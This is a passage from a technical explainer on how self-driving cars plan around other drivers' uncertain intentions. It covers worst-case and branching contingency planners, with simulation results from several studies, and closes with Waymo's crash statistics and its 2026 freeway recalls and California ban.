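In *HyPlan*, Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz (2025) tested newer planners on simulated scenes from situations that a German accident study had identified as the most critical. In each, a pedestrian crosses the road, sometimes from behind a parked car. A POMDP planner on its own crashed in 18.4 percent of scenes and took 16.9 seconds to reach the goal. A neural network on its own crashed in 14.6 percent and took 12.7 seconds, so reasoning about hidden intentions did not by itself make the car safer than a trained network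 did. HyPlan, which uses a network to guide the POMDP search, had the lowest crash rate of the seven planners tested, at 12.4 percent, but was also the slowest, at 20.0 seconds.

### Learning how far a driver may go

A planner can also learn the limits on a driver's behaviour. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* is based on the observation that most drivers use only a small part of their car's braking and steering power. Its planner keeps a separate set of expected accelerations for each nearby car and uses that set instead of the physical limits to calculate the car's reachable set.

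The set starts very small, at 0.2 m/s² forwards or backwards and 0.1 m/s² sideways. Every 0.08 seconds, the software works out the other car's latest acceleration from its movement. If this lies outside the set, the software replaces the set with the smallest ellipse that contains both the old set and the new value. The set never shrinks, so after a driver swerves once, the software keeps allowing for another swerve.

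A tighter limit on a car's acceleration makes its predicted position much more precise. Over 3 seconds, a car that accelerates or brakes at no more than 0.2 m/s² ends within 0.9 m of where it would have been at constant speed. With a limit of 3 m/s², the margin is 13.5 m.

The planner then computes two trajectories that share their first 0.4 seconds. The first is based on the assumption that the other cars hold their speed, and the second stays outside those cars' reachable sets in case they don't. The next section explains such branching plans.

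The researchers tested the planner on recorded motorway traffic. A car in the far left lane moves one lane to the right, pauses, then suddenly moves right again as the ego vehicle approaches at 20 m/s. They ran each planner 33 times, three at each of 11 starting gaps.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Closest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes constant speed, two trajectories | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.86 m/s |
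| Assumes constant speed, earlier method | 18% | 0.35 m | 20.21 m/s |
| Worst case (3 m/s²), two trajectories | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.75 m/s |
| Learned limits, one trajectory | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.28 m/s |
| Learned limits, two trajectories | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.31 m/s |

The full method was 23 percent faster than the worst-case planner by these figures, although the researchers report an advantage of 14 to 20 percent over other methods in their conclusion. Neither part of the method was enough alone. The planner with learned limits and a single trajectory was the slowest in the test, and the one with two trajectories and worst-case limits was hardly faster.

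There were no collisions in 33 runs, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 9 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and all the runs replay one incident. The speed advantage also depends on accurate sensors. When the researchers multiplied the variance of the measurement noise by ten, the average speed fell to 15.9 m/s, about the same as the worst-case planner's.

They also simulated a busy junction where an oncoming car suddenly turned across the ego vehicle's path. Both planners that assumed constant speed collided. The worst-case planner waited for the whole junction to clear, while the new planner slowed, moved aside and passed with 0.55 m to spare. They then had a one-tenth-scale model car overtake another that drove either steadily or erratically. The learned set grew quickly when the other car drove erratically, and the overtaking car gave it more room.

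The safety proof holds only while a driver stays inside the learned set, and only if the time between updates is longer than the 4-second planning horizon. It stops applying when a driver does something new, which is when a guarantee matters most. At the initial sideways acceleration limit of 0.1 m/s², a car driving straight along its lane can drift only 0.8 m in 4 seconds. The planner therefore does not account for a calm driver changing lanes until the change begins, and the ego vehicle may then have too little room to respond.

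Engineers could start with the full worst-case limits, which would restore the stronger guarantee. But the set never shrinks, so the planner would have nothing to learn and would drive like the worst-case planner.

### Reasons to stay with the worst case

The strongest argument for ignoring probabilities is that nobody can check the small ones. Under the expected-cost rule, the planner can go first at the crossroads only if the probability of "straight" is below 3.3 in a million. Confirming this with 95 percent confidence would take about 900,000 cases in which the planner made a prediction with equal confidence and was never wrong.

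Probabilities that are accurate on average can also be wrong in the cases that matter. In *Gating Before Commitment*, Xu and Sankar (2026) trained a small language model to label other drivers' intentions. It was right 89 percent of the time, and its stated confidence was on average within one percentage point of its accuracy. But it recognised only 23 percent of merging drivers and 5 percent of yielding ones. Both groups were small in the test, so the figures are rough, but a planner that relied on the overall accuracy would be unprepared for most merges. Pfaffmann and colleagues found that HyPlan was fastest, but least safe, when they left out the step that corrects the network's confidence.

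Drivers can also change their minds, but Hubmann's model, like the worked example above, assumes that a driver's path is fixed from the start. Suppose that one in a thousand drivers who slow down for the turn realise that it is the wrong street and go straight on. However much a driver slows, the probability of going straight then stays at or above about 0.1 percent. That is 300 times too high for the expected-cost rule, so the ego vehicle should wait under that rule too.

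A forgotten indicator or a car in the turning lane, as in the Cruise crash, can make a planner give the wrong path too much probability. A driver could also learn that a touch of the brakes makes self-driving cars pull out, and brake deliberately to provoke one. Strict elimination is much harder to fool, because it keeps the straight path on the list when a driver touches the brakes.

The worst-case rule also depends on beliefs about how people drive, through its list of paths and its limits on behaviour. Treating every doubt as danger also causes false alarms. Xu and Sankar's system at first counted "uncertain" as half a conflict, which caused all nine false alarms it raised in under six minutes of normal driving.

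A planner can use both kinds of inference for different decisions. At the crossroads, it can use the belief to choose whether the ego vehicle holds 10 m/s or brakes gently from the start, because a wrong guess there leads to a hard stop at worst. It then uses the consistent set to determine whether the vehicle may pass its last braking point.

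## Plans that branch once the path is clear

A planner can delay choosing between waiting and going first by making a *contingency plan*, which has one beginning that is safe whichever path Car B takes and a separate continuation for each path. The ego vehicle drives the shared beginning while watching Car B, then follows the continuation that matches what Car B is doing. Much of the speed of the planner with learned limits in the previous section came from using a contingency plan. With only a single trajectory, that planner was the slowest in the test.

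### Braking early to keep both choices open

In the earlier examples, Car B braked evenly for the corner over the whole 40 m. Suppose instead that its driver brakes late. If Car B is turning right, it holds 10 m/s for 2.1 seconds and then brakes at 2.2 m/s². If it is going straight, it never brakes. The ego vehicle's software needs half a second to recognise the braking, so it can distinguish the two cases at 2.6 seconds.

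That is too late for an ego vehicle that has held its speed. At 2.6 seconds it is 4 m from the crossing area and needs 12.5 m to stop. If it brakes gently from the start, at 1 m/s², it has slowed to 7.4 m/s by then, and the distance left is

$$30 - \left(10 \times 2.6 - \tfrac12 \times 1 \times 2.6^2\right) = 7.4 \text{ m}.$$

The ego vehicle can stop in 7.4² / (2 × 4) = 6.8 m, so it can still either proceed or wait. If Car B has started to brake, the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² and enters the crossing area at about 3.5 seconds. If Car B has not, the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and waits until 6.3 seconds. Under the single worst-case plan, it enters at 6.3 seconds in both cases, so branching recovers 2.8 of the 3.3 seconds lost when Car B turns.

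Waiting is safe whatever Car B does, but going first is safe only if Car B turns. The risk is therefore in mistaking a driver who is going straight for one who is turning.

The gentle braking also causes a delay if Car B goes straight. The ego vehicle then has to brake hard at the end and reaches the crossing area almost at a standstill, whereas under the single worst-case plan it arrives at 2.6 m/s. As a result, it leaves the area about 0.9 seconds later than under the single plan. A planner that minimised only the worst-case delay would reject this contingency plan, although firmer early braking removes the problem, as a later table shows.

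### The plan as one optimisation

Zheng and colleagues write a contingency plan as one optimisation over all its branches. With one branch per scenario $g$, and in slightly simplified form, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u}\quad & \sum_{g\in G} w_g \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k^g, u_k^g) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0^g = x_0, \\
& x_{k+1}^g = f(x_k^g, u_k^g), \\
& d(x_k^g, g, k) \ge d_{\text{safe}}, \\
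& x_N^g \in X_f, \\
& u_k^g = u_k^h \quad \text{for all } k < \tau(g,h).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line adds up each branch's cost $c$, such as delay and hard braking, over $N$ time steps and weights each branch by $w_g$. The next two lines make every branch start from the ego vehicle's current state $x_0$ and follow the car's physics, where $u$ is the steering and acceleration. The fourth keeps the ego vehicle clear of the other cars on every branch, and the fifth makes every branch end in the terminal set, so that a safe plan still exists when the car next replans.

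The last line is the rule of *non-anticipativity*, which requires two branches $g$ and $h$ to use identical commands until the time $\tau(g,h)$, when the ego vehicle can first tell the two scenarios apart. Without it, the best right-turn branch would hold 10 m/s from the start and the best straight-on branch would brake from the start, so the ego vehicle would have to know the scenario at time zero to choose between them.

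Each branch's weight is usually the probability the planner assigns to it. The weights affect comfort and speed but not the collision constraint, which applies in full even to a branch with a weight of 1 percent. The worst-case form minimizes the largest cost of any branch instead of the weighted sum.

Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, bases the branching time on the sensing delay $\delta$, the time the software needs to notice a change. If two scenarios are identical up to time $t-\delta$, the trajectories planned for them must be identical up to time $t$. Car B's two trajectories diverge at 2.1 seconds and the delay is 0.5 seconds, so the ego vehicle's branches may diverge at 2.6 seconds.

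Da proves that a plan is safe if it follows this rule and each continuation avoids collisions in its own scenario. One of the listed scenarios is the real one, but the ego vehicle does not yet know which. At any moment, the scenarios that still fit the observations were identical until $\delta$ ago, so the rule makes the movements planned for them identical until now. By following any one of them, the ego vehicle has so far driven exactly as it would have if it had known the real scenario, and the plan for that scenario avoids collisions.

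Extreme values of $\tau$ also reduce this method to simpler ones. If $\tau$ lies beyond the end of the plan, the branches never split, and the planner must find one trajectory that is safe in every scenario. If $\tau$ is zero, the branches share nothing, and the planner treats Car B's path as known.

### One trajectory, a few branches or a full tree

Overtaking shows most clearly what a single trajectory cannot do. In one of Da's simulations, a car drives at 1 m/s in the right lane and may move left at any moment, while the ego vehicle approaches in the left lane at 10 m/s. Within a few seconds the slow car's reachable set covers both lanes, so no single trajectory can get past. But whichever lane the car chooses, the other is free, so a plan with one continuation for each choice can overtake.

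Da ran a single-trajectory planner and a branching planner on 100 variations of each of four situations. Both planners used the same predicted reachable sets. For the first two situations, Da repeated the batch ten times.

| Situation | Measure | Single trajectory | Branching plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction without priority | Ego vehicle goes first | 11.6% | 35.6% |
| Oncoming car may turn across | Ego vehicle goes first | 33.8% | 57.4% |
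| Passing the slow car | Ego vehicle overtakes | 0% | 100% |
| Merging into a tight row of cars | Runs with a collision | 16% | 5% |

Neither planner had a collision at the junction, and the branching planner had none in the left-turn and overtaking tests either. The collisions while merging happened partly because scripted cars sometimes closed in from both ends. However, the sensing delay of 0.1 seconds makes the branching planner's results look too good. At the junction, the other car either held its speed or braked at 1.5 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, its speed in these two cases differs by 0.15 m/s, which would be hard to distinguish from noise with a real sensor.

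Full min-max control is the other extreme. It lets the other drivers choose again at every step, and the plan contains a response to every sequence of choices. Isele (2019), in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, explains why this is impractical for merging. If each of $n$ cars has $A$ possible actions, every step multiplies the number of branches by $A^n$. With three actions, two cars and ten decisions a second, the 2.6 seconds before the ego vehicle knows Car B's path contain $9^{26}$ sequences, more than $10^{24}$, while the contingency plan has two branches. Controllers that use full trees therefore usually stop branching after the first few steps.

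Isele also considers such a search far too cautious, because hardly any drivers are trying to cause a crash. Isele's planner for tight merges instead weighs the other driver's responses by probability and treats manoeuvres as two-second units. It keeps one worst-case element, which is that for each predicted response, every attempt to merge must leave a way out, such as slowing down and returning to the original lane. The planner therefore discards an aggressive merge that works if the other driver brakes but causes a crash if the driver does not.

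The review by Zheng and colleagues sorts planning methods by whether the planner already knows the hidden fact when it acts. *Reactive* methods, such as Pek's fail-safe trajectories and the Hamilton-Jacobi controller, respond once they have recognised the danger. *Proactive* methods, which include contingency planning, prepare for several possibilities before the planner knows which is true. Engineers mostly use reactive methods for faults in the ego vehicle itself, such as a failed sensor, because the priority is to stop quickly and safely. They increasingly use branching plans when other drivers' intentions are uncertain.

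Branches don't have to come from a list of paths. Some of the first branching plans handled uncertain grip, with one continuation for a normal road and another for ice. Game-theoretic versions take their branches from the different equilibria of a merge, and some recent systems use a neural network to produce the shared beginning and the continuations together. Zheng and colleagues expect future cars to use a branching planner to set the general course a few times a second and a fast reactive check on each command.

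### Simulated tests against a single plan

The most useful comparison for a worst-case planner is with a single trajectory that is safe for every listed path. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison in *RACP*, along with some other planners. Their planner samples many possible shared beginnings and discards those whose risk, counted over every path, is too high. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. For each remaining beginning, the planner finds the lowest-cost acceptable continuation for every scenario, weights the costs by how likely it believes each scenario to be, and chooses the beginning with the lowest total.

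In one test, the self-driving car drives through a T-junction without traffic rules, where two other cars each have two possible manoeuvres, giving four scenarios. In another, it turns left at a junction where other cars may or may not yield. The plans cover five seconds and branch at 2.4 seconds. Mustafa and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each test.

| Planner | Average speed, T-junction | Closest distance, T-junction | Average speed, left turn | Collision rate, both tests |
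|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory safe for all paths | 6.13 m/s | 2.08 m | 5.85 m/s | 0% |
| Branching, probabilities straight from the predictor | 6.58 m/s | 1.94 m | 7.53 m/s | 0% |
| Branching, probabilities updated from observation | 7.02 m/s | 1.58 m | 8.14 m/s | 0% |
| One trajectory for the most likely path | 7.44 m/s | 1.06 m | 8.45 m/s | 3.9% and 3.5% |

The full method was 15 percent faster than the single safe trajectory at the T-junction and 39 percent faster in the left turn. At the T-junction, half of the gain came from branching alone and half from the updated belief. The ego vehicle was faster because it braked later and harder when it had to yield, and it stopped closer to the other cars.

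The second row is modelled on an early contingency planner, *A Non-Conservatively Defensive Strategy for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Zhan and colleagues, 2016). To be defensive without being too cautious, the planner guards against every path the other driver might take only in the short shared part of the plan. According to Mustafa and colleagues, planners of that generation used fixed probabilities and could crash if they misjudged when the other driver's path would become clear.

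The collision figures are somewhat doubtful. In 100 runs the share with a collision must be a whole percentage, so the 3.9 percent must be a share of something else, perhaps time steps. There were also too few runs for the zeros to show much about rare crashes. The single safe trajectory did worst in a third test, overtaking on a motorway from 30 starting positions, where it never completed the manoeuvre. The branching planner took 3.8 seconds on average.

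### When to branch

In the crossroads example, the ego vehicle can branch only between 2.6 seconds, when it recognises Car B's path, and its last braking point, after which it can no longer wait. Braking at 1 m/s² before the plan branches moves the last braking point from 1.75 seconds to 2.7, which leaves a window of 0.1 seconds. Braking harder widens the window.

| Braking until 2.6 s | Last moment the ego vehicle can still stop | Leaves the crossing area if Car B turns | Leaves it if Car B goes straight |
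|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 s | No safe branch | No safe branch |
| 1 m/s² | 2.7 s | 4.7 s | 9.8 s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 4.0 s | 5.2 s | 9.1 s |
| 2 m/s² | No limit | 5.6 s | 8.8 s |
| Single worst-case plan | No limit | 8.8 s | 8.8 s |

The branching plan that brakes at 2 m/s² is identical to the single worst-case plan for the first 2.6 seconds, because the single plan also starts by braking at 2 m/s². The ego vehicle therefore loses nothing if Car B goes straight and saves 3.2 seconds if Car B turns, which makes the branching plan acceptable even if only the worst case matters.

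The gentler plans give up some of that security for a chance to save time, and whether they are faster on average depends on how many drivers turn right. If 30 percent do, the ego vehicle leaves the area after an average of 7.9 seconds when it brakes at 2 m/s² and 8.3 seconds when it brakes at 1 m/s². If 70 percent do, the averages are 6.6 seconds at 2 m/s² and 6.2 seconds at 1 m/s².

Mustafa and colleagues varied the branching time at the T-junction in steps of 0.2 seconds across the five-second plan, running 100 simulations for each value. Early branching made the ego vehicle faster but raised its maximum risk. When the plan branched at 2.0 seconds or earlier, the planner sometimes found no trajectory within its risk limit and had to use the least risky one available. When the plan branched only at the end, its advantage over a single trajectory disappeared.

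With a fixed branching time of 2.4 seconds, the car averaged 7.02 m/s, almost as fast as the 7.05 m/s it averaged when the branching time was set with advance knowledge of when the drivers' intentions would become clear. Two rules that recalculated the branching time at every step gave slightly lower averages of 6.91 and 6.83 m/s. The simple method did well, but the researchers tuned the 2.4 seconds on the same kind of junction. It would not be tuned for a driver who brakes later than those in the simulation.

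Some automatic rules set the branching time to when the predicted trajectories are a fixed distance apart, and others to when the probability distributions of the predicted positions barely overlap. According to Zheng and colleagues, these rules are quick to compute but depend on thresholds that need tuning. A stricter method uses reachable sets to find the latest moment at which every continuation is still possible, as in the second column of the table. A fourth method makes the branching time another variable in the optimisation.

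Taş, Hauser and Stiller (2018), in *Decision-Time Postponing Motion Planning for Combinatorial Uncertain Maneuvering*, reduce the question to whether to decide now or at the next replanning. Their planner calculates both versions in parallel. It then measures how uncertain the other driver's manoeuvre is by the *entropy* of the probabilities $p_i$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is 0.69 for two equally likely manoeuvres, 0.20 for odds of 95 to 5 and zero for certainty. Below a threshold the planner commits. Above it, the ego vehicle drives on in a way that suits both manoeuvres.

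They tested this in one simulated meeting of two cars at a junction without signs, measuring cost as discomfort and lost speed. Over four successive replannings, postponing the decision lowered the cost of following the other car by 35 to 59 percent, but raised the cost of going first in three of the four. Holding back naturally adds less cost when the ego vehicle ends up yielding than when it ends up leading, and the crossroads table has the same pattern.

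A probability threshold can undo worst-case planning without anyone noticing. Zheng and colleagues mention 0.95 as an example of the probability above which a planner might treat a cut-in as certain. Even if the probabilities are accurate, up to one driver in twenty would then do the opposite of what the planner assumed, which is far too many for the ego vehicle to go first at the crossroads.

The ego vehicle can also influence when it learns what another driver intends. In the overtaking test, it first moved towards the other lane, found no safe way to complete the change and went back. On its second attempt, the other car slowed down and let it in. Zheng and colleagues call planners that count on such effects *active*. These planners need a model of how drivers respond, and they carry the risks of relying on cooperation.

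### On real vehicles

Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, tested a branching plan on a real car. MPC stands for model predictive control, the practice of optimising a few seconds ahead, carrying out the first step and then optimising again. Their plan covers six seconds. The first 0.4 seconds are shared, and two continuations follow, such as yielding and driving on. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the two manoeuvres, the planner minimises

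$$w_A\,J(p_A) + w_B\,J(p_B).$$

Unlike in the general formula, strict collision constraints apply only to the shared part of the plan, where full braking must also remain safe with a set probability. The two continuations only carry a penalty for collision risk. The safety guarantee therefore comes from the emergency stop, as in Pek's method, while the branches make the drive smoother. For instance, if the ego vehicle detects an object 15 m ahead that may not exist, it slows gently and keeps full braking available in case the object is real. In a simulation of this case, a conventional planner that treated the doubtful object as real braked harder.

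In the road test, the automated car had right of way at a T-junction. A human driver approached from the side at a speed that suggested they would not yield, so the automated car slowed and kept the option of stopping before the junction. The human driver braked at the last moment, and the automated car accelerated again once the other car was clearly going to stop. Taş and colleagues report success in every run but do not say how many there were, and they tested no other planner on the road for comparison. The other car also sent its position and speed by radio, which removed sensor error from the test. The runs show that the method works on a car and can handle one driver who brakes late, but they give little indication of how often it would fail.

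More recent work has focused on denser scenes. Zheng and colleagues cite planners published in 2026 that ran in tens of milliseconds in heavy traffic with blocked views, both in simulation and on real vehicles. The planners split the optimisation into small problems, solve them in parallel and then make the solutions agree. Engineers have to tune the settings, and bad choices can slow the calculation or make the plan worse.

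### Where the guarantee ends

Da's proof assumes that the real scenario is among those listed. At the crossroads, the list contains a driver who brakes and turns and one who goes straight without braking. It leaves out a hesitant driver like those in the previous section, who brakes for half a second and then goes straight.

Suppose this driver releases the brakes at 2.6 seconds, when Car B is moving at 8.9 m/s. Car B then reaches the crossing area at 4.2 seconds. An ego vehicle that braked at 1 m/s² and took the "go" continuation is in the area from 3.5 to 4.7 seconds, so the two can collide. It could have abandoned the crossing only within about 0.05 seconds of branching. An ego vehicle that braked at 2 m/s² can abandon the crossing until 3.5 seconds. If it detects at 3.1 seconds that Car B is no longer slowing, it is still 8.1 m away and can stop in 4.2 m.

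If the planner adds the hesitant driver to the list, slowing no longer separates the scenarios, because a turning driver and a hesitant one look the same at first. Under non-anticipativity, their branches must stay together until Car B does something only a turning driver would do, such as steering out of its lane. By then most of the time saved is gone. A contingency plan that guards against every kind of driver is therefore nearly as slow as the single worst-case plan, and a faster one has to leave some drivers off the list. Leaving out rare behaviour can be sensible, provided the ego vehicle can still back out after it branches.

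Adding cars creates a second difficulty because every scenario needs its own continuation. Two cars with three possible paths each need nine continuations, or 81 if each driver may change course once more later in the plan. Taş and colleagues allow only two manoeuvres, and each extra one adds a full set of positions and commands to the optimisation. Mustafa and colleagues' planner, written in the slow language Python, took 135 milliseconds on average with one other car and 204 with three. In denser traffic a planner has to drop some branches, and Zheng and colleagues warn that it may drop the critical one.

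The plan also fails if recognition comes too late. If the software took 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5 to notice Car B's braking, the gentlest plan in the table would already have passed its last braking point, and the ego vehicle would have to give up on going first at 2.7 seconds and stop. Slow computation has the same effect. In one of Taş and colleagues' speed tests, computing with a simplified model of the car usually took about 70 milliseconds but once took 759, almost four times the planner's limit of 200.

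Finally, Da points out that if the sensors fail after the ego vehicle has made a branching plan, the vehicle can no longer tell which branch to follow. Only a single trajectory that avoids every reachable set would then be safe, and in traffic such a trajectory may not exist.

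## Caution and progress in driverless taxi services

Most of the planners described so far were tested against simulated drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with no one at the wheel, and the company publishes their crash record.

It is hard to tell how much of that record is due to the planner. Waymo has published an outline of its software, and Mobileye has published the formulas of RSS. To judge how close a company's planner comes to worst-case planning, an outsider would also need to know which paths the planner considers for each nearby car and what limits it assumes on those cars' behaviour. Crash reports don't include this information, and they reflect the whole service, including the sensors and the remote staff whom a Waymo car can contact when a situation is unclear.

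### Crashes per mile

Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers in the same cities. Through June 2026, the rates were:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with an injury, while Waymo had about 180. The next table gives the six most common types of these crashes among human drivers.

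| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Another driver's hidden choice of path matters most at junctions, and crashes there almost disappeared with driverless taxis. The planner may explain only part of the drop, because drunk, distracted and speeding drivers cause many of the human crashes at junctions, and any sober, attentive driver would avoid those.

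Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the same question without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types in federal reports from all driverless operators with the mix among human drivers. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a share of driverless crashes that was about a quarter to a half of their share among human drivers. This result is uncertain because a language model classified the crashes from written descriptions. The difference mostly disappears if every left turn and every unclear movement is counted as this type.

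Waymo's comparison controls for place and type of road by using human crashes from the counties where the taxis operate, leaving out freeways, and giving more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because drivers do not report about 32 percent of them to the police. The comparison does not control for time of day. The human figures include drunk and tired drivers, so they reflect how people actually drive, which is a lower standard than careful driving. Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals.

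*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. The researchers read the description of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas.

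The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly the whole gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it raises 1.27 only to about 1.9. The rest of the gap is probably due to geography, since Waymo gives extra weight to the dense streets where its taxis work, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. The taxis do better than human drivers on either benchmark, but the 90 percent reduction that Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

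### Why other drivers run into the back of robotaxis

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about one in six for human drivers. The robotaxi is the car in front in most of these crashes. Jang found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars rear-ended them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every two-car front-to-rear crash has one driver in each role.

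This could be a sign of over-caution, with the cars braking when the driver behind sees no reason to, but a share can also rise simply because other crashes have become rarer. Crash rates per mile don't depend on how common other crashes are, and Teoh and colleagues calculated them separately for the two roles.

| Two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
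|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The second row covers 13 of Waymo's 64 crashes, or 20 percent, compared with 11 percent of human drivers' crashes. But per mile, other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The sample is small, and the interval for this difference just includes zero.

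Waymo's newer and larger figures suggest a smaller advantage. They don't separate crashes in which the Waymo was in front from those in which it was behind, but the split can be roughly estimated. Human drivers would be in front in about half of the 169 expected injury crashes, or 85. If Waymo's 88 divide in the same 13-to-2 proportion as in the IIHS study, its cars were in front in about 76. The same calculation for crashes with an airbag deployment gives about 29 for both Waymo and human drivers. By these estimates, drivers crash into the back of a Waymo about as often as into the back of any other car.

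If the taxis often braked for no reason, other drivers should hit them more often than they hit ordinary cars, and neither comparison shows that. Caution could still be causing some of the crashes, since needless stops could add as many rear-end collisions as early, smooth braking prevents.

Taxi work may also add some crashes, because taxis stop more often than private cars, to pick up and drop off passengers, and spend their time on busy streets. In 28 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was already stationary. The totals do not separate cars that were waiting at red lights from cars that had stopped in moving traffic, which may have done something unusual.

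To check whether abrupt braking might be distorting the result, Jang looked at how often the car in front was stationary when it was hit. In front-to-rear crashes, 52 percent of the driverless cars in front and 65 percent of the human-driven ones were stationary, and Jang concluded that the data show no such distortion. The check is weak, because a car hit while braking hard is still moving.

Other types of crash give a better hint of caution. When two cars travelling in the same direction scraped sides, the driverless car was stationary 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a human-driven car in the same position. When two cars crossed paths at a junction, the figures were 20 percent and 0.4 percent. These figures would fit a car that stops when unsure and is hit when the other driver misjudges the gap, as the Cruise taxi was in 2022. They would also fit a taxi that has pulled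 up for a passenger. Some of the percentages may rest on only a few crashes.

To settle the question, researchers would need the robotaxi's speed in the seconds before each crash and the reason its software braked. The public crash descriptions are a poor substitute because the operating companies write them, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all contained redactions. Jang used a language model to determine from these descriptions which car had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other car, but the model's answer matched in only 7.

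### Hesitation that causes no crash

Most hesitation doesn't appear in these figures because it doesn't lead to a crash. The figures may also miss some of the harm it causes, because Waymo counts a crash only if there was contact with its own car, the same rule police data use for human drivers. Waymo would count a crash in which someone drives into a robotaxi stopped in the road, but not one in which two other cars collide while swerving around it.

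The evidence on hesitation is anecdotal. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that used police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and videos to document hundreds of incidents. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to attend to stalled robotaxis. In Austin, city leaders said that Waymos had obstructed emergency crews, including those responding to a mass shooting in March 2026. Waymo replied that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Without a count of stoppages per mile, people outside the company cannot tell how common they are.

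Few of these cases clearly involve uncertainty about where another driver will go. In Austin, the robotaxis had to recognise that ambulances and police cars were responding to an emergency and get out of their way, which is a different task from predicting another car's path.

The closest match to this problem is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymos froze across the city. With the traffic lights out, drivers had to work out who would go first without knowing whether the others intended to yield. But SFist reported that the cars were seeking confirmation from remote staff at junctions, so at least part of the delay was a wait for human help. It is unclear whether the planners would have found a safe way through on their own.

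Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*, mentions riders who experienced sudden stops. These stops could come from caution about another driver or from a sensor detecting something that was not there.

Some of the complaints CNN collected are about too little caution. Residents alleged that Waymos had failed to yield to pedestrians, and federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. This crash may be more relevant to the problem of hidden intentions than the stalled cars are, because a planner must allow for what a child near the road might do next.

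A company can reduce hesitation by making its cars more assertive, but crashes might rise. Waymo's main figures cannot show the effect of a single change in driving style because they combine every version of the software. An older total on the same web page allows a rough comparison over time. The first 71.1 million miles included 34 crashes with an airbag deployment, or 0.48 per million miles. The total for June 2026 implies about 45 more in the next 200 million miles, or 0.22 per million. Whatever Waymo changed in the way its cars drive, the rate fell by about half. The fall may not all be due to better driving, because the mix of cities also changed and Waymo sometimes revises its methods.

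### Roadworks, police and the November ban

Waymo's biggest regulatory setbacks of 2026 mainly involved construction zones and flooded streets, not other drivers' intentions. In May, it suspended freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and three other places after a robotaxi reportedly drove through an active work zone. In June, it recalled thousands of cars, which in this industry usually means a software update. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars had driven past ramp closure signs. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area during April and May. Waymo issued a separate recall after cars drove into flooded streets.

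On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department named two incidents. Three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the first incident caused no collisions or injuries.

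The company then stopped freeway driving everywhere, which affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 20, Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

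No amount of caution about other drivers would have prevented the construction incidents. A planner that prepared for every path of every nearby car would still drive into a closed lane if its software treated the lane as open.

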